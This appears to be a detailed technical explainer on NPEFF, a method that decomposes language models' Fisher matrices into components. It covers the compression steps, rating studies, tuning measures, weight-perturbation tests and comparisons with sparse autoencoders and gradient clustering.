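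The method then reduces the rank of G with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites G as a set of perpendicular directions ordered by strength. Keeping only the strongest directions gives the best approximation of G at the reduced rank. With 64 combinations to start, cutting the rank to 8 gave a similarity of 0.90 to the uncut version, so the cut changed the result no more than a new random start did. Cutting the rank to one still gave 0.75, compared with 0.51 for a single random combination, because the SVD keeps the strongest direction while a random combination blends them all.

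### Reducing the number of parameters

Each remaining row still has 360 million entries, so NPEFF compresses it with another random projection, this time over the parameters. This is the same type of sparse projection that Marks and colleagues applied to gradients before clustering. To compute each compressed number, NPEFF divides the row into equal blocks, picks one entry at random from each block, and adds or subtracts it with equal probability. The blocks are sized so that each original entry contributes to 32 compressed numbers on average.

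In the TriviaQA comparison, each compressed row had 8,192 numbers, about 44,000 times fewer than the original row. Each block had 256 entries, so each compressed number combined about 1.4 million original entries. Storing the projection matrix would take 32 numbers per parameter, so the program regenerates its entries from a random seed whenever it needs them.

The factorisation can run entirely on compressed rows because both updates use only dot products and weighted sums of the rows. If the projection preserved every relevant dot product exactly, the coefficients at every step would be the same as without it, and each compressed vector would be the projection of the corresponding full one. Random projections preserve dot products only approximately. When unit vectors spread over many parameters are compressed to 8,192 numbers, the typical error in their dot products is about 0.01, which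 matters little for strong similarities but can exceed very weak ones.

### Recovering a direction in the weights

Researchers can rank examples using the compressed vectors, but can't tell from them which weights to change. To test a component by altering the model, they need a vector with 360 million entries, and infinitely many such vectors have the same 8,192-number projection. Matena and Raffel choose among them with compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries.

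Compressed sensing picks the vector x that has the right projection and the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose there are three unknown entries and two measurements, x₁ + x₃ = 2 and x₂ + x₃ = 2. Both (0, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0) fit, as does anything between them. The absolute values sum to 2 for the first and 4 for the second, so compressed sensing returns (0, 0, 2), which has a single nonzero entry. If the original vector was (2, 2, 0), this answer is wrong. The technique therefore relies on the original vector being sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero or close to it.

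In practice, NPEFF finds an approximate match by minimising ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − b‖²/(2μ), where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, b is the compressed vector, A is now the parameter projection, and μ sets the weight on sparsity relative to accuracy. The solver comes from Hale, Yin and Zhang (2007), *A Fixed-Point Continuation Method for l_1-Regularized Minimization*. It needs only multiplications by A and its transpose, which can be done without storing A, and it usually takes a few seconds at most per component.

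Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, worked out how sparse a vector must be for exact recovery. If k of the vector's N entries are nonzero and N is much larger than k, exact recovery becomes very likely once the number of measurements m reaches about 2k ln(N/m). For 360 million parameters and 8,192 measurements, this allows about 380 nonzero entries, or roughly one in a million. A million measurements would allow about 85,000.

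Donoho and Tanner assumed noiseless measurements with normally distributed random weights. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015) proves that the threshold is the same for a large class of other random projections. NPEFF's sparse scheme, which picks one entry from each block, may not belong to that class. The numbers are best taken as a rough guide.

Some evidence suggests that the assumption is not literally true. In 2023, Matena and Raffel kept only the 65,536 largest of about 330 million entries in the factors of each Fisher matrix for the language model BERT. The difference between the truncated matrix and the original was typically about 85% as large as the original, so much of the sensitivity was spread over very many small entries. These matrices were for single examples in a different model, and a component shared by many examples could be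 sparser. Still, vectors with only a few hundred nonzero entries seem unlikely.

The reconstruction may still be useful. Matena and Raffel chose one of the solver's settings because it worked best when they used the vectors to change the model, which suggests treating the result as a workable direction rather than an exact copy of h. The direction is good if moving the weights along it changes the right predictions, and this is what they test.

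### The 2023 version

The earlier method had the same objective but made the matrices smaller by discarding small numbers. It ignored answers whose probability was below a threshold, such as 0.003 for an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and kept a fixed number of the largest entries for each example. This keeps the components in the original parameter space, so they don't need to be reconstructed. But truncation distorts the matrices systematically. It always removes weak, widespread sensitivities, and two examples with similar gradients may lose different entries. A random projection adds noise but treats all the parameters alike.

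A diagonal variant, D-NPEFF, keeps only the diagonal of each Fisher matrix. Each diagonal has one non-negative entry per parameter, however many answers there are, so factoring a collection of diagonals is ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation. The approximation loses all information about how weights work in combination. In the logistic model, the predictions for inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) depend on perpendicular directions in parameter space, but the two Fisher matrices have the same diagonal after scaling, so D-NPEFF can't distinguish them.

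D-NPEFF also has less protection against arbitrary solutions. Gillis shows a table with three rows and four columns that has two different exact non-negative factorisations with three components each, which would lead to different interpretations of the same data.

On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, most components from the full matrices appeared to have a recognisable theme, compared with about half of those from D-NPEFF. On the image classifier, however, the full matrices produced far fewer interpretable components than D-NPEFF, and the examples within them were noisier. Matena and Raffel suspected that truncation was the cause, since the same number of entries had to represent many more plausible answers. If so, the poor result on images is due more to compression than to using full matrices, and random projection removes that problem.

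### G-NPEFF

G-NPEFF is a variant that needs less computation because it keeps only one gradient for each example, that of the answer ŷ the model considers most likely. It replaces the Fisher matrix with g(ŷ)g(ŷ)ᵀ, then scales and factors the matrices in the same way. It needs no correct labels, because ŷ is the model's own prediction. Unlike gradient clustering, G-NPEFF can give an example several coefficients, and it treats opposite gradients as the same.

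With two possible answers, the gradients for both lie along the same line, so G-NPEFF and NPEFF start from identical matrices. With three or more, G-NPEFF loses the information in the other answers' gradients. It also has more trouble representing mixtures. If an example's gradient is (1, 1)/√2, an equal combination of the h₁ and h₂ used earlier, every entry of its matrix is 0.5. The best approximation from h₁ and h₂ is diag(0.5, 0.5), which misses both off-diagonal entries and leaves half of the matrix's squared size unexplained. A new component along the gradient would fit the matrix exactly.

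The same is true of any rank-one matrix. A non-negative sum of rank-one components can reproduce it exactly only if all the components point along the same line. G-NPEFF's objective therefore favours giving each frequent combination of factors its own component, as a clustering method would. The same applies to full NPEFF on tasks with two answers. On tasks with more than two answers, the full Fisher matrix can record separate sensitivities to h₁ and h₂, as it does for input C.

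## What do the examples that share a component have in common?

Matena and Raffel interpret an NPEFF component by ranking the examples by coefficient and reading the ones at the top. In the 2026 version of their work, they did this with SmolLM2-360M on four tasks.

| Task | Input | Possible answers | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Sentence or phrase from a film review | 2 sentiments | 512 |
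| Yahoo Answers Topics (YAT) | Question posted on Yahoo Answers | 10 topics | 2,048 |
| CLINC150 | Request to a digital assistant | 151 intents, such as "freeze account" | 512 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia question | Any next token | 2,048 |

The researchers gave the model each input in a short prompt, without fine-tuning it for these tasks. The examples that share a component are therefore task inputs that the trained model handles similarly, and they don't show what data it was trained on.

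For each task, they printed the top five examples of ten randomly chosen components. Many of these lists have an obvious subject. One SST2 component contains remarks about running times, such as "seems twice as long as its 83 minutes", and one YAT component contains questions about email problems. In other lists, the examples share a form. The top questions in one TriviaQA component are statements with the last word missing, like "Garuda Indonesia is the country's official national?" A few lists have no clear subject, such as one that combines the jam in a Manchester tart, the colour of holiday-camp coats and the note that orchestras tune to.

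Even when the examples in a list are clearly alike, several labels can fit them. The TriviaQA questions about the year somebody died share a subject, an opening phrase and a type of answer, and the list doesn't show which of these the model uses. Near-repetitions make labelling harder. In one CLINC150 component, the top five examples are all versions of "can you put a stop on my bank account", so any property of that sentence would fit as a label.

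### How often readers find a theme

Matena and Raffel ran a rating study on YAT and TriviaQA to measure how often components have a theme. For each task, they prepared 100 groups of five examples. Half the groups contained the top five distinct examples of a component, and half contained random examples as a control. Two people and Google's Gemini 3 Thinking model judged whether each group had a common theme, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". "Maybe" counted as a yes in the results.

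| Task | Rater | Theme in component groups | Theme in random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAT | Human | 78% | 3% |
| YAT | Gemini | 96% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Human | 90% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | Gemini | 88% | 0% |

The low rates for random groups mean that the raters weren't inventing a theme for any five questions. Some themes were debatable, though, since the two people disagreed on 11 of the YAT groups (11%). They reported a theme in a random group only three times, so at least eight of those disagreements concerned component groups. The study also covered only 50 of the 2,048 components for each task, so the human figures have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

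A more serious limitation is that the control used random examples, not random directions. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) used both. BERT represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers ranked sentences by one of these numbers (a neuron) or along a random direction in the same space. Annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another.

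The same could happen with Fisher matrices. Similar inputs are likely to have similar matrices, so examples ranked by sensitivity to an arbitrary weight change might also share a theme. Random baselines also do well in research on sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for features from trained language models and from models with random weights.

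The rating study therefore shows that most component lists are coherent, but not that NPEFF's particular directions make them so. Matena and Raffel also changed the model's weights along those directions, which tests this more directly.

### Shared predictions and shared labels

Matena and Raffel also used a measure that needs no raters. They call a component prediction-tuned if the model gives the same prediction for all of its top 16 examples. They call it LnP-tuned ("labels, not predictions") if the 16 examples share a true label but not a prediction.

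They treat LnP-tuned components as the clearest single sign that a method has found factors behind polygenic predictions, which depend on several factors at once. Suppose a component represents praise for an actor, which makes the model favour "positive". In some reviews, another factor may outweigh the praise, so the model answers "negative". The component's top reviews then all have the true label "positive", but the model's predictions for them differ. If every prediction depended on a single factor, they argue, each factor would always produce the same prediction.

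Differing predictions alone would be weak evidence, because a component that grouped examples at random would also include examples with differing predictions. The shared true label makes random grouping unlikely. If two labels were equally common, 16 randomly chosen examples would all have the same label only about once in 33,000 draws.

Matena and Raffel compared NPEFF with G-NPEFF, gradient clustering, a sparse autoencoder trained on activations, and SVD applied to either gradients or activations. SVD coefficients, unlike those from NPEFF, can be negative. This table gives the percentage of components that are prediction-tuned:

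| Method | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69.1 | 35.7 | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| G-NPEFF | 69.5 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 85.7 |
| Gradient clustering | 100 | 99.9 | 96.9 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| SVD of gradients | 19.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| SVD of activations | 11.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The percentage of LnP-tuned components is below, without TriviaQA, which has no fixed set of labels:

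| Method | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 15.0 | 1.9 | 20.5 |
| G-NPEFF | 14.6 | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| Gradient clustering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.98 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| SVD of gradients | 1.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| SVD of activations | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

NPEFF and G-NPEFF perform almost identically on SST2 because their matrices are the same when there are only two answers. They differ sharply when there are more. On CLINC150, most G-NPEFF components follow the model's prediction, and only 1.8% are LnP-tuned, compared with 20.5% for NPEFF. This is probably because an LnP-tuned component depends on information about answers the model didn't choose, which G-NPEFF discards. A further experiment supports this explanation. When Matena and Raffel built the Fisher matrices from a sample of the model's likely answers instead of random combinations of all of them, the share of NPEFF components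 on CLINC150 that were LnP-tuned fell to 11.3%. Sampling often misses the correct answer if the model gives it a low probability.

The sparse autoencoder has more LnP-tuned components than G-NPEFF on both YAT and CLINC150, although few of its features are tuned in either sense. Matena and Raffel point out that activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the prediction. For example, a feature for mentions of medicine could be interpretable but appear in questions with many different labels. The tuning measures therefore favour methods that start from the model's outputs, and they are a poor guide to an autoencoder's overall quality.

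The autoencoder was also unusually small. It had as many features as NPEFF had components. The model's activations have 960 entries, so the autoencoder had about half as many features as entries on SST2 and CLINC150, and about twice as many on the other tasks. Korznikov and colleagues describe 16 to 64 times as many features as entries as typical. The comparison therefore doesn't show how NPEFF would fare against an autoencoder of normal size.

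Matena and Raffel also tested two other models on SST2 and YAT, and NPEFF again had the highest share of LnP-tuned components. On SST2, its share was 20.9% for SmolLM2-1.7B and 16.0% for GPT-2 Medium. On YAT, its lead was small in absolute terms, with 1.4% for SmolLM2-1.7B and 4.3% for GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.9% and 2.5% for the autoencoder.

### What the tuning measures miss

If 16 examples share a true label but the model's predictions for them differ, at least one prediction must be wrong. A model that made no mistakes would therefore have no LnP-tuned components, no matter how many factors influenced its predictions. SmolLM2-360M made many mistakes on SST2 (63.8% accuracy). LnP figures are useful for comparing methods on the same model and task, but a lower figure on another task might only mean that the model is more accurate there.

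Matena and Raffel acknowledge that the measure also misses any factor that misleads the model. If the model treats every mention of an Oscar as praise, the examples in that component may have different true labels, so the component isn't LnP-tuned even though it describes real behaviour. On YAT, about 62% of NPEFF's components are neither prediction-tuned nor LnP-tuned. The measures don't show whether these components are meaningful, but the raters' results suggest that many of them have a theme.

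Differing predictions don't always require several factors, either. In one of Michaud and colleagues' gradient clusters, the model continued numerical sequences, and a single module for that skill would give a different number each time. Requiring a shared true label removes most such cases. Near-repetitions can still be a problem, because 16 rewordings of one request will share a label. If the model predicts one intent for some rewordings and another for the rest, the component counts as LnP-tuned even though its examples have little in common beyond their wording.

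### Praise for film-makers

Matena and Raffel tested two chosen components on edited and newly written examples. Component 20 from SST2 appears to represent praise for a named person's work on a film. Of the component's top 128 examples, the model predicted "positive" for all of them, 121 have the true label "positive", and 106 mention someone by name. One refers to "savvy director robert j. siegel and his co-writers".

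A Gemini model rewrote the 128 examples in two ways, keeping the structure of each. Making the reviews negative reduced the average coefficient from 0.192 to 0.014, and removing the names instead reduced it to 0.094. Praise therefore seems essential to the component, and a name helps but isn't necessary.

With two possible answers, the scaled Fisher matrix doesn't depend on which answer the model prefers. A changed prediction therefore can't by itself have lowered the coefficients for negative reviews. The new wording must have changed which weights the prediction was sensitive to.

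But Matena and Raffel also found new reviews that fit the description but have a coefficient of exactly zero. These include praise for Tarantino's dialogue, Peele's direction and performances by Streep and Dafoe. Another review praises an actress without naming her. Its opening, "combining grace with grit, her multifaceted performance showcases incredible range", has a coefficient of 0.120 on its own, but the full sentence's coefficient is zero.

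They suggest two explanations. The component may require some further property that the new reviews lack, or the model's processing of other parts of the review may crowd it out. The result for the shortened sentence favours the second explanation, which could happen because of how NPEFF fits coefficients. Suppose component 1 points along (1, 0), component 2 points along (0.8, 0.6), and an example's matrix lies exactly along component 2. Changing the weights along component 1 would still affect this example 64% as much as an equal change along component 2. But component 2 reproduces the matrix by itself, so the best coefficient for component 1 is zero.

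An example can therefore have a coefficient of zero and still be sensitive to the component's direction, if other components already account for that sensitivity. A researcher could check whether the zero-scoring reviews are sensitive to component 20's direction by computing hᵀFh for each one.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for the same kind of failure on a larger scale. They gave a language model 15 text excerpts that activated an autoencoder feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitation by the language model doesn't explain these failures, because human judges considered 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable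 from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

By that measure, only about 6% of the interpretable features had low sensitivity. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues first excluded rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found lower average sensitivity in autoencoders with more features. There is no comparable rate for NPEFF, because Matena and Raffel examined only two components this way and don't report how many of their new reviews had a coefficient above zero.

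### Questions about favourites

The top 128 examples of component 1040 from YAT all ask about somebody's favourite thing, usually in entertainment or music. A question about Coldplay has the highest coefficient, and Matena and Raffel tried different spellings of it.

| Question | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| What is your favorite Coldplay Song? | 0.569 |
| what is your favorite Coldplay Song? | 0.542 |
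| What is your fav Coldplay Song? | 0.390 |
| What is your Favorite Coldplay Song? | 0.362 |
| What is your favourite Coldplay Song? | 0.330 |
| what's your favorite Coldplay Song? | 0.321 |

The component depends more on the word "favorite" than on its meaning. Capitalising one letter of the word lowers the coefficient by more than a third, though the component is still present after every change. The top 128 questions had an average coefficient of 0.259, which fell only to 0.196 when "least favorite" replaced "favorite", but to 0.109 with "preferred". The smaller drop for "least favorite" makes sense for a task about topics, since a question about someone's least favourite song is still about music.

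Most surprisingly, the simpler question "What is your favorite song?" has a coefficient of zero for component 1040, as do the same questions about a movie, a book and a character. Their largest coefficients are for components 207 and 2037, whose top examples include similar general questions. Adding a qualifier, such as the name of a band, made the coefficient for component 1040 positive again. But a few questions without a qualifier also have substantial coefficients for this component, including 0.260 for "What's your favorite symphony?"

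Matena and Raffel suggest that component 1040 might serve as a fallback for questions about favourites that have no more specialised component. They also tried qualified questions about cities, animals, file formats, numbers and memories, which all had positive coefficients, though generally lower than those of questions about entertainment. An accurate description of the component thus has to mention the other components, which someone who reads only its top examples wouldn't know about.

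Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, called absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as when a feature fails to activate on some inputs that contain its concept, though its top examples still look precise. The paper describes an experiment by Chanin and colleagues in which a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activated instead. Autoencoder training encourages absorption by penalising how many features are active or how strongly they activate. NPEFF has no such penalty, but components 207 and 2037 may have a similar effect on component 1040, since its coefficient can fall to zero wherever they already fit the matrix.

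### Testing a label beyond the top examples

A label can fit every top example and still be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. Raters who see only those pictures can't tell that "animal" is a worse label than "pet", because every picture shows an animal. They also need to see animals that don't activate the neuron, such as a bear or a flamingo. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of studies that ask people to judge descriptions, and recommends measuring how well a description predicts a neuron's activity across all inputs.

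Of the top 128 examples for SST2 component 20, 121 are positive reviews by their true labels and 106 mention a name. As a label, "positive review" fits more of these examples, but it wouldn't distinguish component 20 from other SST2 components that also have positive phrases at the top of their lists, including one about romantic comedies.

A label can also be too narrow, especially if the examples are similar. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compared descriptions written from real passages that activate a feature with descriptions written from less varied, artificial ones. The descriptions from real passages matched 71% of other passages that activated the feature, while those from artificial passages matched only 38%. Lists full of near-repetitions, like the one about stopping a bank account, may be just as misleading.

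*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a test that can detect both kinds of error. A language model writes text that doesn't fit the proposed label but might still activate the feature. It also writes paraphrases of top examples that fit the label but might not activate the feature. Matena and Raffel did some of this testing by hand, and it substantially changed the interpretation of both components.

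Ideally, the examples should also come from more than one dataset. For one BERT neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents or other objects. The list for component 1040 comes entirely from Yahoo questions. NPEFF can compute coefficients for new examples, so a researcher could look for the component in other collections of questions if the prompt and the possible answers stay the same.

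## Do the components show what the model actually uses?

Matena and Raffel describe each component as a processing strategy, which they define as a part of the model that is important for how it processes a group of examples. Under this definition, a direction in parameter space can be a strategy if the predictions on some group of examples depend on it, even if the model follows no procedure that a person could describe. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "strategy", which is usually a procedure, such as noticing praise for an actor and treating it as a sign of a positive review.

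Matena and Raffel changed the model's weights along individual components and measured which predictions changed, because coherent lists of top examples aren't enough to show whether a component meets even the weaker definition.

### Changing the weights along a component

The test has five steps:

1. Recover the component's full-length vector from its compressed version, using compressed sensing.
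2. Remove the vector's overlap with the other components.
3. Move the model's weights a fixed distance along the resulting direction.
4. For each example, compute the KL divergence between the old and new predictions.
5. Divide the average divergence on the component's top examples by the average on random examples. The result is the KL ratio.

The overlap matters because components are rarely perpendicular. Suppose a model has two weights and two components, h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0.28, 0.96), and that one example depends only on h₁ and a second only on h₂. Moving the weights by 0.1 along h₁ gives a predicted divergence of 0.005 for the first example and 0.0004 for the second. Removing the overlap with h₂ changes the direction to (0.96, −0.28). Moving the weights by 0.1 in this new direction gives a predicted divergence of 0.0046 for the first example and zero for the second.

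Matena and Raffel got the best results by leaving very similar components out of this step. Subtracting a nearly parallel vector would remove most of the direction they wanted to test. They also moved the weights in both directions, because h and −h represent the same component, and reported the higher KL ratio, which raises the figures somewhat.

For SmolLM2-360M, the geometric mean of the KL ratios was well above 1 on all four tasks:

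| | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ratio | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |

On SST2, for example, the predictions on a component's top examples moved 16.5 times as far as those on random examples. Some of these ratios are imprecise. The CLINC150 ratio comes from only 32 components, and it ranged from 9.4 to 21.6 across five runs with different random starts. On SST2, where Matena and Raffel tested 128 components, the range was 13.2 to 16.5.

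They ran the same test on GPT-2 Medium with three of the alternatives to NPEFF. For gradient clustering, they used the centre of the cluster as the direction.

| Method | KL ratio, SST2 | Norm ratio, SST2 | KL ratio, YAT | Norm ratio, YAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 37.0 | 0.93 | 34.4 | 0.87 |
| G-NPEFF | 37.0 | 0.93 | 30.6 | 0.90 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.77 | 0.92 | 9.66 | 0.79 |
| SVD of gradients | 14.7 | 1.24 | 5.40 | 0.83 |

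Some predictions, especially uncertain ones, respond strongly to almost any change in the weights. If a component's top examples were mostly of this kind, it would have a high KL ratio even if its direction were arbitrary. To check for this, Matena and Raffel compute a norm ratio, which is the average norm of the top examples' Fisher matrices, before scaling, divided by the average norm for random examples. In most cases it is slightly below 1, so the top examples are a little less sensitive than average to changes in general. In a more extreme case from an earlier draft of their paper, the norm ratio was 0.072 and the KL ratio was 18.6 for a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The top examples had matrices about 14 times smaller than average, yet their predictions moved much further, which general sensitivity can't explain.

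The low ratios for gradient clustering show that some directions taken from gradients are less selective than others. One possible reason for the especially low ratio on SST2 is that clustering separates examples with opposite gradients, even though moving the weights along the line they share affects both groups.

### What a high KL ratio shows

NPEFF has an advantage in this test because its objective is closely related to what the test measures. In the formula for the predicted KL divergence, each component contributes a separate term. If the change in the weights is perpendicular to every component except one, only that component's term remains. With Wᵢⱼ for an example's coefficient and αᵢ for the norm of its matrix before scaling, the KL ratio is then approximately

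(average of αᵢWᵢⱼ over the top examples) / (average of αᵢWᵢⱼ over random examples).

In the earlier factorisation example, inputs A, B and C had coefficients of 1, 0 and 0.71 for h₁, and α was 1 for all three. If A is the top example and all three inputs serve as the random sample, the predicted KL ratio is A's coefficient divided by the average of the three, or about 1.76. The calculation uses only the matrices and does not show how the model is organised internally.

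Since the top examples are the ones with the largest coefficients, the formula predicts a high KL ratio for them in any model if the components approximate the Fisher matrices reasonably well, the recovered direction is close to the right one, and the change in the weights is small enough for the approximation to hold. None of these conditions is guaranteed. In particular, compressed sensing assumes that the original vector is very sparse, which may not be true. The high ratios are therefore good evidence that the recovered directions are usable, but much weaker evidence that each one belongs to a separate module.

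In the 2026 tests, Matena and Raffel took the top examples from the data they had used to learn the components. Some of the selectivity could therefore come from components fitted to peculiarities of those examples. Their other versions suggest this isn't the whole explanation. In 2023, they used the diagonal variant, D-NPEFF, to learn components of an image classifier from 20,000 images, then measured KL ratios on 30,000 others. The median ratio was 4.81, although they had also chosen the sign of each weight change to have a large effect on the component's top images.

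In the later draft, they checked whether components keep their meaning on new data. Of the components whose top SST2 examples all had the same prediction, 86% showed the same pattern on held-out examples. For TriviaQA, human raters compared lists of top questions from the original and held-out sets, and saw a common theme in 78% of pairs from the same component and 15% of pairs from different components. Overfitting therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the components.

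Even a fully held-out perturbation test would be partly circular, though, because NPEFF computes the coefficients of new examples from their Fisher matrices. Choosing examples by their content would avoid this, such as the newly written reviews that match the description of SST2's component 20 (praise for film-makers) but have a coefficient of zero. If moving the weights along component 20 changes the predictions on these reviews about as much as on the top examples, the description is probably right and the zeros are a side effect of the factorisation. If the predictions barely change, the component represents something narrower.

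### Sensitivity to an unused weight

A model can also be sensitive to a weight that it doesn't use. Suppose a logistic model classifies film reviews with one weight for each word, and the weight for "popcorn" is zero. The word has no effect on any prediction. However, the gradient for that weight depends on whether the word appears in the review, not on the weight's current value. The model's prediction for any review that mentions popcorn is therefore sensitive to the weight, unless the prediction is almost certain.

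If enough reviews mention popcorn, NPEFF could learn a component for them. Its top examples would have an obvious theme, and raising the weight would change the model's predictions for them but not for other reviews. The component would have a high KL ratio even though the model ignores the word "popcorn".

Setting the weight to zero, instead of moving it by a chosen amount, would show whether the model relies on the word. The predictions would stay the same for "popcorn" but would change if the weight were large. An equivalent test for NPEFF is harder to design, because a component can combine weights from many layers and it isn't obvious what value would switch it off. Still, removing something the model already does would test what it uses more directly than adding an arbitrary change.

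An untrained network would be another useful control. It has learned no strategies, but it still has Fisher matrices, and the KL formula still applies. If NPEFF found components with clear themes and high KL ratios in a network with random weights, the same results in a trained network would be little evidence of what it had learned.

Earlier work gives reason to take this possibility seriously. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar autoencoder scores for trained and random networks across many Pythia sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem extends to many interpretability methods, including those that intervene on a model to test for causes. The title refers to a study in which standard analyses of brain scans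 appeared to show a dead salmon responding to social situations.

In their 2023 version, Matena and Raffel also tested the components with TCAV, which finds a direction in a model's activations that separates a group of examples from random ones, then checks whether moving along it consistently raises or lowers the probability of an answer. Every NPEFF component for the sentence-pair model gave a statistically significant result for at least one answer, but so did every cluster from a simple baseline that grouped examples by their activations. The result therefore doesn't favour the components over ordinary groups of similar examples.

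### Models with known mechanisms

A decomposition is easier to judge when the correct answer is known. For their 2023 version, Matena and Raffel used TRACR, a program that converts a simple algorithm into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network had 23 layers and 23.5 million parameters and solved its task perfectly.

The task was a simplified form of logical inference. The network received two statements, each with "all" or "some", a subject and an object, and had to classify whether the first implied the second. For example, "All cows eat grass" counts as implying "Some bovines eat plants". The actual subjects and objects came from a hierarchy of 23 types of building, so the network had to determine whether one type was a subtype of another.

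Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF on 1,616 inputs. They counted a component as a match if its top 128 examples all shared a property that the algorithm uses. 30 components matched when NPEFF used 32, and 92 matched when it used 128. The criterion is demanding because the top 128 examples make up 8% of the data and a single exception rules out a match.

However, most of the properties were simple. In the run with 32 components, 20 matched the presence of a particular object in the first statement and 5 matched a particular object in the second. A method that sorted the inputs by their words, without looking at the network, could also find these groups. The algorithm mainly compares the two statements, but only one component matched a relation between their subjects or objects. Four matched particular pairs of quantifiers, such as "all" followed by "some", which determine the rule the algorithm applies.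 The larger run had up to 13 matches for relations and 15 for pairs of quantifiers.

These results show that NPEFF can recover properties that a network uses, including some that involve both statements. A comparison with groups formed directly from the inputs would show how much the Fisher matrices contributed. Matena and Raffel caution that trained networks may process information differently from those TRACR constructs.

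Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* reports a less favourable result from a related method. Mayner, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied techniques that split a network's weights into small pieces and then have to decide which pieces belong to the same mechanism. Mayner compared ten similarity measures on 20 small networks whose mechanisms were known, and had predicted that a measure based on the Fisher matrix would do best.

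The Fisher measure grouped the pieces no better than chance. It scored −0.01, on a scale where 1 means that the groups match the true mechanisms perfectly and 0 is the score expected by chance. Grouping pieces that were important on the same inputs scored 0.99. The Fisher measure did better on 27 artificial decompositions, scoring 0.36, but in those cases the rival measure carried no useful signal.

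Mayner's experiment doesn't test NPEFF, which groups examples rather than pieces of weights. Mayner's Fisher measure captures only how pieces affect the output, whereas the gradients in NPEFF also depend on the activations that feed into each weight. K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher matrix that includes those activations, is probably closer to NPEFF. It scored 0.25, which is better than chance but far from recovering the mechanisms.

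Sensitivity can mislead when separate mechanisms respond to different inputs but have the same effect on the output, because they can look alike when a method compares their effects. Mayner constructed such cases in the experiment. When the inputs that triggered the mechanisms were uncorrelated, grouping by shared activity scored 0.48 higher than grouping by the Fisher measure.

### Correcting wrong heuristics

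If a component represents a mistaken rule, changing the weights along it might make the model more accurate. Matena and Raffel tried this in 2023 with a BERT model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The researchers kept the 512 components they had already learned and fitted 64 more to examples the model got wrong. The model was wrong on at least half of the top 16 examples for 41% of the new components, compared with 4.3% of the original ones. One new component contained sentences that added "light" to a colour. For example, the model was told that a child is wearing a red shirt and wrongly concluded that the shirt is light red. In another, the model treated missing details as contradictions. It judged that a man "eating something with a spoon" could not be eating ice cream.

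Some of the apparent errors came from inconsistent labels. One component contained inferences about people's feelings. According to the dataset, two girls laughing together are having fun, but a man waterskiing on a lake might not be. The model predicted that they were all having fun. Changing the weights can't reliably correct such cases, because the labels follow no clear rule.

Matena and Raffel then changed the weights along 48 components on which the model was often wrong. In four cases, its accuracy rose by at least 0.5%. They call this mostly a proof of concept. The success was limited partly because Fisher matrices don't show which answer becomes more likely when the weights change, so disrupting a component can move a prediction from one wrong answer towards another. They suggest adding information from the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to move the weights to make the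 correct label more likely.

It is hard to tell how much the four successes reveal about the components without a comparison with random changes of the same size. Unless a model's loss is already at a minimum, about half of very small random changes to its weights will reduce the loss. This model was trained on a different dataset, MNLI, so its weights were probably not optimal for the new data. With 48 components and two directions to try for each, a few improvements could occur by chance. It would also help to know whether the gains came from the examples with high coefficients. A general improvement on other examples would suggest that the change did something other than correct the intended heuristic.

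### Strategies and in-context learning

The 2026 version uses components to study in-context learning, in which a language model performs better when its prompt includes solved examples, even though its weights don't change. SmolLM2-360M classified 63.8% of the SST2 film reviews correctly with no examples and 91.6% with six. The examples might let the model process reviews in a new way, or might help it make better use of information it already extracts.

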